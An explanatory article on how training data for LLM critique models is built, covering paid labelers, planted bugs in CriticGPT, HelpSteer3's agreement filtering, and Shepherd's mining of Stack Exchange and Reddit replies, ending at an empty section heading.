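# Where the training data for critique models comes from: human writers, online forums and stronger models

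## What is a critique model, and what is in its training data?

A critique model is a language model trained to read a question and an answer and write what is wrong with the answer. The text it writes, called a critique, names one or more faults or confirms that the answer is sound, and often suggests a fix. It usually comes with a short judgment, called the verdict, which can be a plain "right" or "wrong". *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language models as judges, distinguishes three other kinds of verdict: scoring an answer, ranking several answers, and selecting the best one.

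Most chatbots will criticise an answer on request, though not always well. *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a small critique model of the same name and compared it with other models. Alpaca, a general-purpose model, tended to praise every answer it read. SelFee, a model trained to give feedback, often wrote vague remarks or ignored the answer and tried to answer the question instead. General-purpose models have since improved so much that they now often write the training data for smaller critique models. That data consists of critique demonstrations, which are examples that pair a question and an answer with a critique for the model to imitate.

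### What critiques are for

Critiques can help people evaluate a language model's work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked paid labelers at OpenAI to list every fault in short summaries of longer texts. Labelers who also saw eight model-written critiques found about 50% more faults. Other labelers had deliberately hidden flaws in some of the summaries, and labelers found these 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. The people who hid the flaws judged 71% of the critiques that labelers wrote with assistance to be valid, compared with 73% of those written without it, so most of the extra faults were real.

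A critique can also guide revision. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, used human-written feedback and edits to train separate models to draft a response, give feedback on it, and edit the draft using that feedback. Results on a benchmark of open-ended requests improved as the models generated more drafts, feedback and edits. But in the experiments of Saunders and colleagues, revising with a critique beat revising without one only when they sampled several critiques and kept the most promising, and small models gained almost nothing.

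Recent work has focused most on using critique models to supply rewards. A generative reward model writes a critique of one or more answers and then gives a verdict, which developers use to train another model or to pick among its outputs. Older reward models return only a number. Generative reward models are attractive for tasks such as creative writing or role play, where no program can check the answer.

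The correctness of a critique matters more when a training run acts on its verdict than when a human evaluator reads it. The evaluator loses some time on a false critique but can discard it, whereas the training run has no human reader to do so.

### One training example, taken apart

Saunders and colleagues print an example built on a short story about a quiet king who never gives orders and does everything himself. The story ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve", Minecraft being a video game. The parts are these:

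- **Question:** the story, with a request to summarize its setting.
- **Answer:** a summary that places the story in a medieval kingdom, describes the king as good and active, and calls the narrator a child who wonders why the king is so different.
- **Verdict:** yes, the answer has a flaw.
- **Critique:** "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game."
- **Revision (optional):** nearly the same summary, now with the kingdom located in the video game Minecraft.

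The printed example has one more label, which marks the critique as helpful. That label is a meta-critique, a judgment of whether a critique is itself correct and complete. Here it is a single "yes", but it can be a long text or the output of a separate model. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), for instance, describes a model that looks for errors in mathematical proofs, and a further check that removes many of the nonexistent errors it reports.

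Each training example is one string of text containing the story, the question, the answer, a fixed question about whether there are any critiques, the yes or no, and the critique itself, in that order.

In the dataset above, every critique follows a "yes", so the trained model will produce a complaint even about a perfect answer if asked for one. The probability it gives to "yes" is used to decide whether to ask. Wang and colleagues' dataset for Shepherd also includes critiques that find an answer largely right and suggest improvements. *CriticGen* (2026) uses four fields in a fixed order: a score, a reason, a suggestion and a rewritten answer. When the verdict is a preference between two answers, the example includes both and the critique compares them.

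### Who wrote the answer, who wrote the critique, who checked it

Descriptions of critique data as "human" or "synthetic" run together three separate choices.

The flawed answer in a training example usually comes from a language model, often the same one that the critiques will later help to improve, since its natural mistakes are the ones worth catching. Other examples use planted errors, which are mistakes put into an answer on purpose. Planting errors has the large advantage that whoever does it knows the correct critique in advance, but the errors may not look like the ones models make unprompted.

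Training data also differs in who wrote the critiques: paid people, visitors to an online forum, or a stronger language model. Training one model on text written by another is called distillation, and the model that writes the critiques is called the teacher. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, used GPT-4 as a teacher on a large scale. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, have the model write its own critiques, pointing out that the most advanced models have no stronger teacher to copy. For narrow tasks, an ordinary program can write the critiques. Saunders and colleagues used one for the addition of two six-digit numbers, where it named the wrong digit and gave the right one.

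The remaining choice is who decides that the critique is correct, which gets the least attention and probably deserves the most. Often only the writer does. In other datasets the writer and the checker are quite different, so the labels "human" and "synthetic" are no longer useful. For *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) took pairs of model-written answers that people had already compared, had GPT-4 write a critique of each pair, and discarded cases where GPT-4 preferred a different answer from the one people had chosen. Models wrote all the text, but human preferences determined which critiques were kept. Yu and colleagues filter self-written critiques against human preferences in much the same way.

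In both cases the human judgment covers only the verdict, so a critique that argues badly for the right answer passes without anyone having to read it. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) has GPT-5 comment on each step of a solution, and discards the example if GPT-5's score for the final answer disagrees with a rule-based program's check. It also doesn't separately check the comments on the earlier steps. *CriticGen* keeps a score only when several teacher models agree on it, which guards against one model's mistakes but not against mistakes they share.

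*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique only if a model that uses it to revise an answer gets the new answer right. Since a model might fix its answer despite a useless critique, the method also checks that the critique was relevant and useful as guidance. This comes closer to judging the text itself, but it requires questions whose answers someone can verify.

### Learning by imitation

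The simplest way to use critique demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which the model learns to reproduce given texts word by word. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model so that the tokens of the demonstration become more probable. For one example the quantity to minimize, the loss, is

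L = −Σ log p(critique token | question, answer, earlier critique tokens)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the critique. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) writes the same loss for the critique as a whole; splitting the critique into tokens gives the sum.

With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. The opening words of the Minecraft critique could begin any critique, so they soon add little to the loss. Most of the discovery is in the last two words, "video game", which add a lot to the loss if the model has not taken the story's ending into account.

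The question and the answer appear in the formula only as conditions. Saunders and colleagues mask them out, so the model receives them as input but the loss excludes them. Li and colleagues likewise compute the loss only on the output. Without the mask, training would also teach the model to write the flawed answer.

A weakness of imitation is that its formula has no term for truth, so training pushes the model toward a false critique in the data as strongly as toward a true one. Training also gives the model no credit for a sound critique that is worded differently or points out another real flaw, unless that critique resembles the demonstration.

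### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own critiques instead of imitating a fixed text. Each critique gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes imitation as updating the model token by token and reinforcement learning as tuning the response as a whole; reinforcement learning also gives the model examples of what to avoid, which imitation does not.

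An outcome reward depends only on whether the verdict matches a known label. If people preferred answer A and the model ends with "A", it gets full marks regardless of what it wrote before that. Such labels are plentiful, so the reward is easy to compute. But a model choosing between two answers can easily be right by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model picks the better answer, but its critique describes both as factually correct, while the human critic found historical errors in the other one. An outcome reward would reinforce that mistake because the final choice was right.

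They also tried to measure how often a correct verdict comes with a flawed critique, by having a model compare critiques with human-written ones. They counted the critique as flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those from a much smaller open model. These figures may be somewhat high, because a critique could be marked as flawed for making a valid point that the human writer had left out. Still, the problem was much rarer in mathematics, where a correct final answer almost never came with invalid reasoning, since it is hard to reach the right number by chance.

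A process reward depends on the quality of the critique itself. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has a model compare a critique of a proof with the notes of human experts. An exact match earns 1, a basic match 0.75, a poor match 0.5, and a wrong verdict on the proof 0. The verdict still matters a lot, since a critique that reaches the right one for poor reasons earns 0.5. Other recent systems add a process reward to an outcome reward. Some of them, including the one in *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), learn what a good critique should contain from a small set of human-written critiques.

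### Why a critique is harder to label than a preference

Critiques have no fixed set of possible values, unlike preferences between two answers, which have two, or three with ties. People may disagree about which answer is better, but checking a model's choice against the recorded preference takes a single comparison.

A mismatch with a reference critique is weak evidence of error, at least when the reference lists only some of the faults. The reference critique of the Minecraft summary is that the setting is a video game. Another reader could fairly object that the question was about the setting while most of the summary is about the characters, which the revised summary does not fix. A model that made this second objection would not be wrong, even though its critique would share almost no words with the reference.

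A critique also has to be useful as well as true. "The summary repeats the word king" is true of the same answer but hardly worth saying. Saunders and colleagues ran into this problem, and sometimes asked labelers to mark which critiques were clearly helpful and which were nit-picky. They also asked for one fault per critique and a severity grade from minor to critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as serious as the one below.

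A critique can also reach the right verdict but overlook the main problem. On the seven-point scale that Wang and colleagues used to evaluate Shepherd, a critique that clearly says a wrong answer is wrong but misses the important errors gets a 5. It must point out the most important errors to get a 6, and also make very practical suggestions to get a 7. In *EnGRICH*, Li and colleagues assess a critique by the key points it should cover, and a checking model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. This kind of marking takes much more work than recording a preference, and someone must first decide what the key points are.

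The main sources of critiques differ in who does each of these jobs:

| Source of critiques | Who wrote the answer | Who wrote the critique | Who decides that it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid labelers (Saunders and colleagues) | Mostly the model in training; sometimes a person planting an error | Paid labelers | The writer, with occasional quality checks |
| Paid experts (Wang and colleagues, Shepherd) | Mostly language models | Expert reviewers | The expert, who sees a correct answer, plus a quality review |
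| Online forums (Wang and colleagues, Shepherd) | Forum users | Other forum users | Votes, later edits to the answer, keyword filters |
| Stronger model, unfiltered (Cui and colleagues) | A pool of 17 models | GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
| Stronger model, filtered (Li and colleagues, answer pairs) | Various models | GPT-4 | Earlier human preferences, for the verdict only |
| The model itself (Yu and colleagues) | Responses in preference data | The model in training | Human preferences, for the verdict only |
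| A program (Saunders and colleagues, synthetic tasks) | The model in training | Hand-written code | The same code |

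## How do paid people write critiques for training?

To critique an answer, people first have to find something wrong with it, which is often harder than writing the critique. Four collections of paid critiques from 2022 to 2025 each handled this differently. In the first, OpenAI gave labelers texts short enough to check by reading. Meta showed its writers the correct answer. OpenAI later had people insert the errors themselves. NVIDIA sent each answer to several people and kept the critiques of those who agreed.

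The models from these projects are all out of date. Researchers still train on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset in late 2026, while the three older collections matter mostly for their methods and for what they showed about people as critics.

### Labelers who check by reading

Saunders and colleagues employed contractors fluent in English and paid them by the hour. The main task was topic-based summarization, or summarizing one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, and the task took people about ten minutes at most. Saunders and colleagues collected the data in three rounds and trained a new model after each one so the next round could use its output.

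In the first round, labelers wrote up to eight questions about a passage and answered them. In the second, they read the new model's answers, rated each from 1 to 7, and wrote a series of critiques, starting with the most serious. The instructions ruled out broad remarks such as "This answer could be better". Labelers also classified many of the faults as missing relevant information, errors or bad writing. For some of the data, they highlighted the sentences in the passage that the answer had missed, or the words in the answer that were wrong.

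Labelers had to write at least one critique of any answer rated below 7, and an answer without critiques went into the training data as flawless. This label was wrong whenever the labeler missed a flaw. In the later experiment on assistance, labelers working alone found something to criticize in 54% of the model's summaries, while those who also saw model-written critiques did so in 78%. The experiment used longer passages than the training data, and some of the extra critiques were invalid. Even so, a fair number of the "flawless" summaries in the training set probably had faults that the labelers missed.

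In the third round, labelers read 8 to 16 model-written critiques of each answer and marked which ones were helpful. They could also add their own critique if they thought of a substantially better one. For topic-based summarization, the final training set had 15,277 critique demonstrations and 41,724 helpfulness labels. Labels are much quicker to collect than demonstrations because someone who has read the passage once can judge a dozen critiques of the same answer.

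Saunders and colleagues then had labelers judge critiques from three sources: people, the trained critique model, and InstructGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose model of the time. The critique model was helpful more often than InstructGPT, but people clearly did better than both. The comparison favored people somewhat because it used only answers in which a person had already found a fault, so faults that only a model would have noticed didn't count. The critique model had also learned only by imitation, so it was unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written.

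### Writers who can see the correct answer

Wang and colleagues at Meta hired reviewers for Shepherd through a vendor, RWS Moravia, because they thought the work was too demanding for crowd workers. The reviewers had to have native English, strong writing skills and at least a high school degree. The paper calls them experts, but they did not need to know the subject.

They didn't need that knowledge because each saw the question, a correct answer and the answer to criticize side by side. The questions came mainly from ten public datasets, eight on reasoning and two on summarization. Some datasets already included wrong answers. For the others, Wang and colleagues had language models write out their reasoning step by step, which often produced realistic mistakes.

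Reviewers assigned each fault to one of six types:

- **Arithmetic:** a mistake in a calculation.
- **Coherence and deduction:** steps that don't follow from each other, or a missing step.
- **Consistency with context:** a detail that contradicts the question.
- **Veracity:** information that is wrong or irrelevant and does not come from the question.
- **Redundancy:** needless or repeated information.
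- **Commonsense:** a failure to use everyday knowledge.

The guidelines paired good critiques with bad ones. In one example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the answer gives 48/2 as 22. The critique "48/2=24" is bad because it corrects the mistake without explaining it. A good critique identifies the first step as wrong, gives the right value, and works out the new total of 72.

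Wang and colleagues later removed all critiques of two types, redundancy and consistency with context, because they found them unhelpful. Removing the redundancy critiques makes sense, since the guidelines' example is a complaint that a correct solution mentions twice that Parker chews 120 pieces of gum a month, which is true but hardly matters. Removing the consistency critiques is more puzzling, because the example there is an answer that says Anakin caught 5 fish when the question says he caught 10, a plain error that a critique model ought to catch. Perhaps the reviewers' actual critiques of this type were poor, but removing them left Shepherd with fewer examples of how to spot answers that misread the question.

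Wang and colleagues also removed examples where a reviewer had flagged an error in the supposedly correct answer or found the question too complex to work on. If an answer had several faults, they joined the critiques into one paragraph with words like "Firstly" and "Besides". This left 1,317 examples, about a third of them from a single dataset of school mathematics problems. In nine of the ten main datasets, more than half of the faults were in coherence or deduction. They combined these examples with a larger set from online forums, and the critique model improved as they added more of the paid writers' examples.

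Showing writers the correct answer makes their critiques more accurate, but the trained model won't have that answer when it writes its own. The model can redo a calculation to check that 48/2 is 24, but if a demonstration corrects a fact it doesn't know, imitation may mostly teach it to make confident corrections. Consistent with this, Shepherd gave wrong verdicts more often than ChatGPT in human evaluation, although there could be other reasons, including its small size.

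### Planting a bug and describing it

The next OpenAI project moved from summaries to computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained CriticGPT, a critique model based on GPT-4. Saunders and colleagues had already asked labelers to write some deliberately flawed summaries, and the new project made planted errors the main source of training data. A typical task went like this:

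1. A contractor takes a short piece of Python code that ChatGPT wrote and edits it to add a subtle bug.
2. The contractor explains the bug, as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. An existing critique model reviews the code three times, and the contractor checks that it misses the bug at least once. Nobody enforced this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
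4. The same contractor reads four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth comes from the contractor's own explanation.
5. The contractor scores each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentions the planted bug, whether it misses a severe problem, whether it contains a nitpick or an invented problem, and how good it is overall.

A reward model then learned to predict the overall scores, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this reward model scored highly. The contractor's explanation now showed what a good critique had to mention, rather than serving as text to imitate. The paper's token counts imply about 7,300 tasks with a human-written explanation. These explanations averaged 126 tokens, compared with 310 for the models' critiques. When other people rescored the explanations, McAleese and colleagues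 found that contractors tended to score their own too generously.

To compare people with CriticGPT, OpenAI asked contractors from the same pool to review code without help for *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per critique. The code contained naturally occurring bugs, meaning ones that ChatGPT had made by itself. Raters who didn't know the source of each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones 62.8% of the time. They preferred CriticGPT's to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time, which is the source of the paper's 63% figure. On planted bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

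Two years earlier, people had clearly been the better critics. Since then, both the models and the task had changed, and reviewing code requires more specialized knowledge than checking a short summary. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to contractors making fewer comments, and then to their gaps in knowledge of particular Python libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. They also think some people could certainly beat the models. But these were the contractors OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT, so the result cast doubt on paying similar people to write critiques of code from scratch.

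### Catching more bugs and inventing more bugs

However, people rarely reported problems that didn't exist. CriticGPT did this less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people. Part of the reason is that a critique with more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one.

A single critique can contain both a correct objection and an unsupported one. In one example, a user wants a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with those characters. CriticGPT correctly flags this as insecure, because a different folder whose name starts the same way would also pass. It also criticizes the code for opening files only for reading, which it says could create vulnerabilities, though nothing in the request suggests that this is a problem.

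McAleese and colleagues built a search method that lets its user choose between longer and more cautious critiques. The model has to quote a piece of the code and comment on it. It does this in four different ways, the reward model picks the best two, and the process repeats for four rounds. From the 28 resulting critiques, the method chooses the one with the highest value of

score = r + b × n

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of quoted pieces of code, and b is a bonus that the user sets. A higher bonus favors longer critiques, which catch more bugs and also invent more. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for training another model.

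When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, they often deleted some of its comments but less often added their own. Raters preferred the resulting critiques to those by unaided contractors 60.4% of the time, and the resulting critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own.

CriticGPT was also useful outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which had nothing to do with programming. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The gap is large, but the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized. On difficult programming-contest problems, critiques did not significantly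 help contractors tell working solutions from broken ones.

### Do planted bugs resemble natural ones?

McAleese and colleagues compared the planted bugs with natural ones, which contractors had caught in ChatGPT's code during ordinary rating work, and found them only partly alike. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find. They also covered a different mix of errors, and CriticGPT learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Without the search method, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs.

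The natural bugs were also an unusual sample, because a person had already noticed every one of them. A critique model would be most useful for catching the natural bugs that people overlook, and neither set included any of these.

Even so, models trained without planted bugs did much worse on both kinds of bug in automated tests, where GPT-4 replaced human raters. McAleese and colleagues suspect the reason is how consistently people rate critiques. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary faulty code was better, but agreed considerably more when they knew about a specific bug. The main benefit of planting a bug therefore seems to be more reliable ratings, which can make up for some lack of realism.

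McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant the errors, which might make the planted errors more like the mistakes models make unprompted. They did not release their dataset, because it came from the data used to train ChatGPT. Other groups could copy the method but had to collect their own critiques.

### Thousands of annotators and a filter for agreement

HelpSteer3 is much larger and covers many more subjects. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA took requests that people had sent to chatbots and had a range of models answer them. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, then recruited over 7,000 annotators in more than 80 countries. Those who reviewed code or scientific answers needed a relevant degree or work experience. Annotators were allowed to search the internet but not to use language models, and both vendors took measures to enforce the ban.

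Three to five annotators reviewed each answer. Each wrote a critique of 50 to 250 words that began with a fixed sentence calling the answer not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, and then gave reasons. Annotators saw two answers to the same request before submitting either critique, which discouraged them from being too harsh about small problems.

Wang and colleagues used agreement between annotators as a sign of quality, because the annotators had no correct answer to compare against and no planted error to find. For each answer, they kept the three critiques whose helpfulness ratings were closest to each other. They had read some of the early data and found that outliers "tend to be mistaken", for example when one annotator called an answer slightly helpful and four others called it perfectly helpful. If even the closest three ratings were far apart, they dropped the example.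 The final dataset has three critiques for each of 81,642 answers, or almost a quarter of a million critiques. Nearly half of the answers are to general requests, and the rest involve code, science or languages other than English.

The filter uses only the ratings, so the three critiques can still give different reasons. In one example, the request is the two words "Tourism marriage", and the answer explains destination weddings. Two annotators call the answer mostly helpful, but one praises the effort to make sense of a vague request, while the other objects that a bullet point about "unique experiences" is generic and unnecessary. A third calls it perfectly helpful. All three critiques passed the filter because their ratings were close.

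### What the agreement filter removes

The filter can remove a correct critique when its objection is serious enough to change the rating. If one annotator runs a piece of code and finds that it crashes, while four others only read it and rate it highly, the filter removes the only correct critique. Ratings alone don't show whether an annotator who disagrees with the others was unusually careful or careless.

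A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an answer has a serious error that each of five annotators has a 20% chance of noticing, independently of the others. Those who notice it give a low rating, and the rest give a high one. At least one annotator will find the error about 67% of the time. But critiques that mention it pass the filter only if at least three annotators find it, which happens about 6% of the time. Filtering therefore cuts the share of critiques that mention the error from one in five to roughly one in seventeen.

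Filtering for agreement works well when an error is easy to see. If each annotator has an 80% chance of noticing the error, the share of critiques that mention it rises from 80% to about 94%. The filter favors whatever most annotators would say, so it removes many careless mistakes. But it also leaves the critique model with fewer training examples of the errors people tend to miss, where help would be most valuable.

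Dropping examples on which annotators still disagree widely has a similar drawback. Wang and colleagues explain that such disagreement usually means someone overlooked or misunderstood something important. This is a good reason to distrust the ratings, but it also suggests that the dropped answers contain something easy to overlook. Another reviewer could have settled some of these cases, at extra expense.

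The team did look into disagreements in another part of the project, where separate annotators edited answers according to the critiques. Some editors ignored critiques they disagreed with. In a sample the researchers inspected, the critique writers were right much more often than the editors. They think this was because finding a serious fault meant more work for the editors but not for the critique writers. An annotator can therefore be in the minority or the majority for reasons that have little to do with the answer.

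### How much did the trained feedback help?

Wang and colleagues tested their critique model (which they call a feedback model) and their editing model on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests. More than half of the requests are about programming. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score measures how often the tested system wins. The starting model was an NVIDIA model with 70 billion parameters.

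| Setup | Arena Hard score |
|---|---|
| Starting model alone | 85.0 |
| Starting model criticizes and edits its own answer | 84.6 |
| Trained feedback, starting model edits | 85.4 |
| Trained editor, no feedback | 84.5 |
| Trained feedback and editor, imitation only | 86.4 |
| Trained feedback and editor, with reinforcement learning for the editor | 87.0 |
| Best of 16 answers, no feedback or editing | 88.5 |
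| 8 answers, each edited using more feedback, best one chosen | 91.0 |
| The same, with a newer model choosing | 92.7 |

In the most direct comparison between trained and untrained feedback, the starting model does the editing in both cases. Trained feedback scored 85.4 and the model's own feedback scored 84.6. Most of these scores have a margin of error of about ±1.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. On MT Bench, another benchmark, the model's own feedback scored higher. It was also four to five times as long as the trained feedback and often included requests for more detail, which made the edited answers much longer.

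The evidence is somewhat better that feedback helps an editor trained to use it. With feedback, the editor scored 86.4, and an editor trained on the same edits without feedback scored 84.5. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of easier requests, the editor did better without feedback. Wang and colleagues conclude that specific criticism helps with difficult answers but isn't needed for simple ones.

The headline score of 92.7, from March 2025, was higher than the 90.4 of OpenAI's o1-preview and the 92.3 of DeepSeek R1, but only part of it came from critiques. Choosing the best of 16 answers, without feedback, raises the score from 85.0 to 88.5. With a similar amount of computation, the system with feedback and editing reaches 91.0. A newer model for choosing the best answer added the final 1.7 points. Wang and colleagues don't report how well that model would do with unedited answers, so the 2.5-point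 difference between 88.5 and 91.0 is the fairest guide to what feedback and editing added together.

Because the feedback model imitated people, many of its critiques described what was good about an answer and suggested no improvements. When Wang and colleagues generated ten critiques and passed three to the editor, they estimated that only about two of the three were useful. They then generated up to 64 critiques and chose those with the most words like "however", "lack" and "but". With more usable critiques per answer, the score rose from 87.0 to 89.0.

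Model size also mattered, because the same human critiques helped only when the model trained on them was large enough. Feedback and editing models with 8 billion parameters, trained in the same way but without reinforcement learning, lowered the starting model's score to 83.9.

In a small check, human judges rated the full system's answers better than the starting model's in 16 cases, worse in 7 and about the same in 21. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would happen about 9% of the time, so the check only mildly supports the benchmark results.

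### Newer collections use people as checkers

High-quality human critiques remain scarce and expensive, so newer projects try to get more use out of each one. Li and colleagues, for example, took the 12,000 human critiques behind *EnGRICH* from HelpSteer3. Other projects have changed what they ask people to do or how they handle disagreement.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a collection of critiques of creative writing, including essays, film reviews and fiction. Three annotators independently compare two texts and assess each one. Gemini-3-Flash then merges similar points, removes vague ones and resolves conflicts. Unlike in HelpSteer3, an objection that only one annotator raised can remain in the final critique, but the model may remove it if it conflicts with what the others wrote.

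Gemini-3-Pro, rather than people, wrote the training critiques for *MuseCritic* (2026), a critique model for songs, and eight music experts checked them. Two experts listened to each song and looked mainly for factual errors and claims that the recording didn't support. If either expert rejected a critique, Gemini revised it and the experts reviewed it again, until the dataset had 2,199 accepted examples. One objection was therefore enough to stop a critique, whereas HelpSteer3 removes a single critique that disagrees with the others. Because the experts mostly judged what a critique said, they may not have noticed when it left out something important.

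*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) contains 951 critiques of arguments about subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Models wrote 478 of them. A small group of experts, including the researchers, rated how central each critique's target was to the argument, how strong and correct the critique was, and how clearly it was written. A rating took 5 to 15 minutes even for short texts, and one person gave 946 of the 1,458 ratings. When two experts disagreed strongly, they discussed the case and could add a revised rating, but the original stayed in the dataset. This process preserves minority opinions, but it would be hard to run with 7,000 annotators.

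One of their examples shows why such careful ratings are useful. It is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what someone believes, and the moral claim comes in with the second premise, so the objection is weaker than it sounds. Three experts rated the critique's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated it at 0.9.

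Like the older collections, these newer ones cover single answers, short texts or songs. Work by AI agents can involve many files and long series of actions, so critiques of it would be much harder for a paid person to write or check. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in 2024, noting that CriticGPT had trained on short answers and that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer.

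## How are critiques mined from question-and-answer forums?

People on question-and-answer forums correct each other without pay, and the sites record how other readers voted on each correction. Wang and colleagues at Meta drew most of Shepherd's training data from these corrections. The paid reviewers supplied 1,317 of its about 8,000 examples, which leaves roughly 6,700 from forums.

### From a thread to a training example

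The forum data came from two places. One was Stack Exchange, a network of 173 sites that includes Stack Overflow, the largest site for programming questions. The other was an archive of Reddit, which consists of separate communities called subreddits. Many subreddits exist for entertainment or for sharing news, so Wang and colleagues picked 16 where people ask questions and expect serious answers:

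- **Science and engineering:** r/askscience, r/AskPhysics, r/AskEngineers
- **Humanities and social science:** r/AskHistorians, r/AskAnthropology, r/AskSocialScience, r/askphilosophy
- **Professional and practical advice:** r/AskDocs, r/AskVet, r/AskHR, r/AskAcademia, r/askcarguys, r/AskCulinary, r/AskBaking
- **Other:** r/explainlikeimfive, for simple explanations, and r/AskScienceFiction, for questions about fictional worlds

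A thread on these sites is already structured much like a critique demonstration. The post's title and subtitle become the question, a comment made directly on the post becomes the answer, and a reply to that comment becomes the critique. Each has a score, its upvotes minus its downvotes.

Good question-answer pairs were easy to find this way, but many had no usable critique, because replies are often jokes or further questions. Wang and colleagues wanted only replies that suggest an improvement to a mostly correct answer or point out an error in a wrong one.

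### The filters, in order

1. **Wording.** They kept replies that contained a phrase from one of two lists. Phrases such as "agree", "indeed" and "you're right" suggested that the answer was mostly correct. Phrases such as "wrong", "incorrect" and "beg to differ" suggested that it was not.
2. **Edits.** They also collected replies after which the answer's author edited the answer. This was a second way into the dataset, not a further test for replies that had matched a phrase.
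3. **Votes, for mostly correct answers.** The answer needed a score of at least 10 and the reply at least 2.
4. **Votes, for wrong answers.** The reply needed a score above 2 and also had to outscore the answer.
5. **One critique per post.** They kept the reply with the highest score.
6. **Profanity.** An automatic checker scored the text for offensive language.
7. **Links and media.** They dropped examples with web addresses, images or videos, since Shepherd reads only text.
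8. **Follow-up questions.** They removed replies that asked more about the original question instead of addressing the answer.

The phrase lists are crude. The list for agreement includes "not what I think", and a simple text search would find "agree" inside "disagree" and "wrong" inside "not wrong". The profanity filter, as described, removes text that scores below 0.8, which makes sense only if a high score means clean language.

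### What the vote rules keep and drop

The invented cases below show how the rules for wording and votes work together.

| Reply | Reply's score | Answer's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is wrong", and the answer is wrong | +7 | +3 | Kept |
| "This is wrong", but the answer is correct | +7 | +3 | Kept |
| "This is wrong", and the answer is wrong | +25 | +40 | Dropped |
| "You're right about small files, but this crashes on large ones" | +25 | +40 | Kept, as advice on a mostly correct answer |
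| "This is wrong", and the answer is wrong | +2 | −5 | Dropped |

The filter treats the first two cases the same because votes are its only information about the answer. In the third case, it drops a correct objection because the wrong answer was popular, even though 25 more people voted for the objection than against it.

Comparing the two scores is biased against the reply, because fewer people read it. If 400 people read the answer and one in ten votes for it, the answer scores +40. If 100 of them also read the reply and one in four votes for it, the reply scores only +25, even though a much larger share of its readers voted for it. The answer may also have received most of its votes before anyone objected.

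Most of the remaining objections are therefore to answers that readers had already rejected or hardly noticed. Objections to convincing wrong answers tend to be lost, much as HelpSteer3's agreement filter removes critiques of errors that most annotators miss.

In the fourth case, the same fault gets through because the reply opens politely. The example then teaches the model that the answer was mostly fine, which may be too lenient a judgment of code that crashes.

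### A rude reply that passed

Wang and colleagues give an example from Stack Overflow in which a user asks whether Internet Explorer, Microsoft's old web browser, will ever support "border-radius", a setting that rounds the corners of boxes on a web page. The answer is that Microsoft doesn't plan to add it to version 8 and has announced nothing about later versions. The answer also includes a rumor that version 8 will be the last one for Windows XP.

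The critique begins, "You are obviously wrong, because IE9 is supposed to support CSS3 too". CSS3 is the web standard that includes border-radius. The writer says that Internet Explorer doesn't seem to be dying, and ends by asking someone to please kill it.

The first objection was useful, and version 9 did support border-radius when it came out in 2011. But "supposed to" is hearsay, and the answer may have been accurate when it was written. The training example has no dates, so the model has no information about whether the answer was careless or written before the news. The second objection misreads the answer, which said only that Windows XP would get no later version. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the whole critique, including the insult, which is rude but not profane.

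### What forum critiques offer

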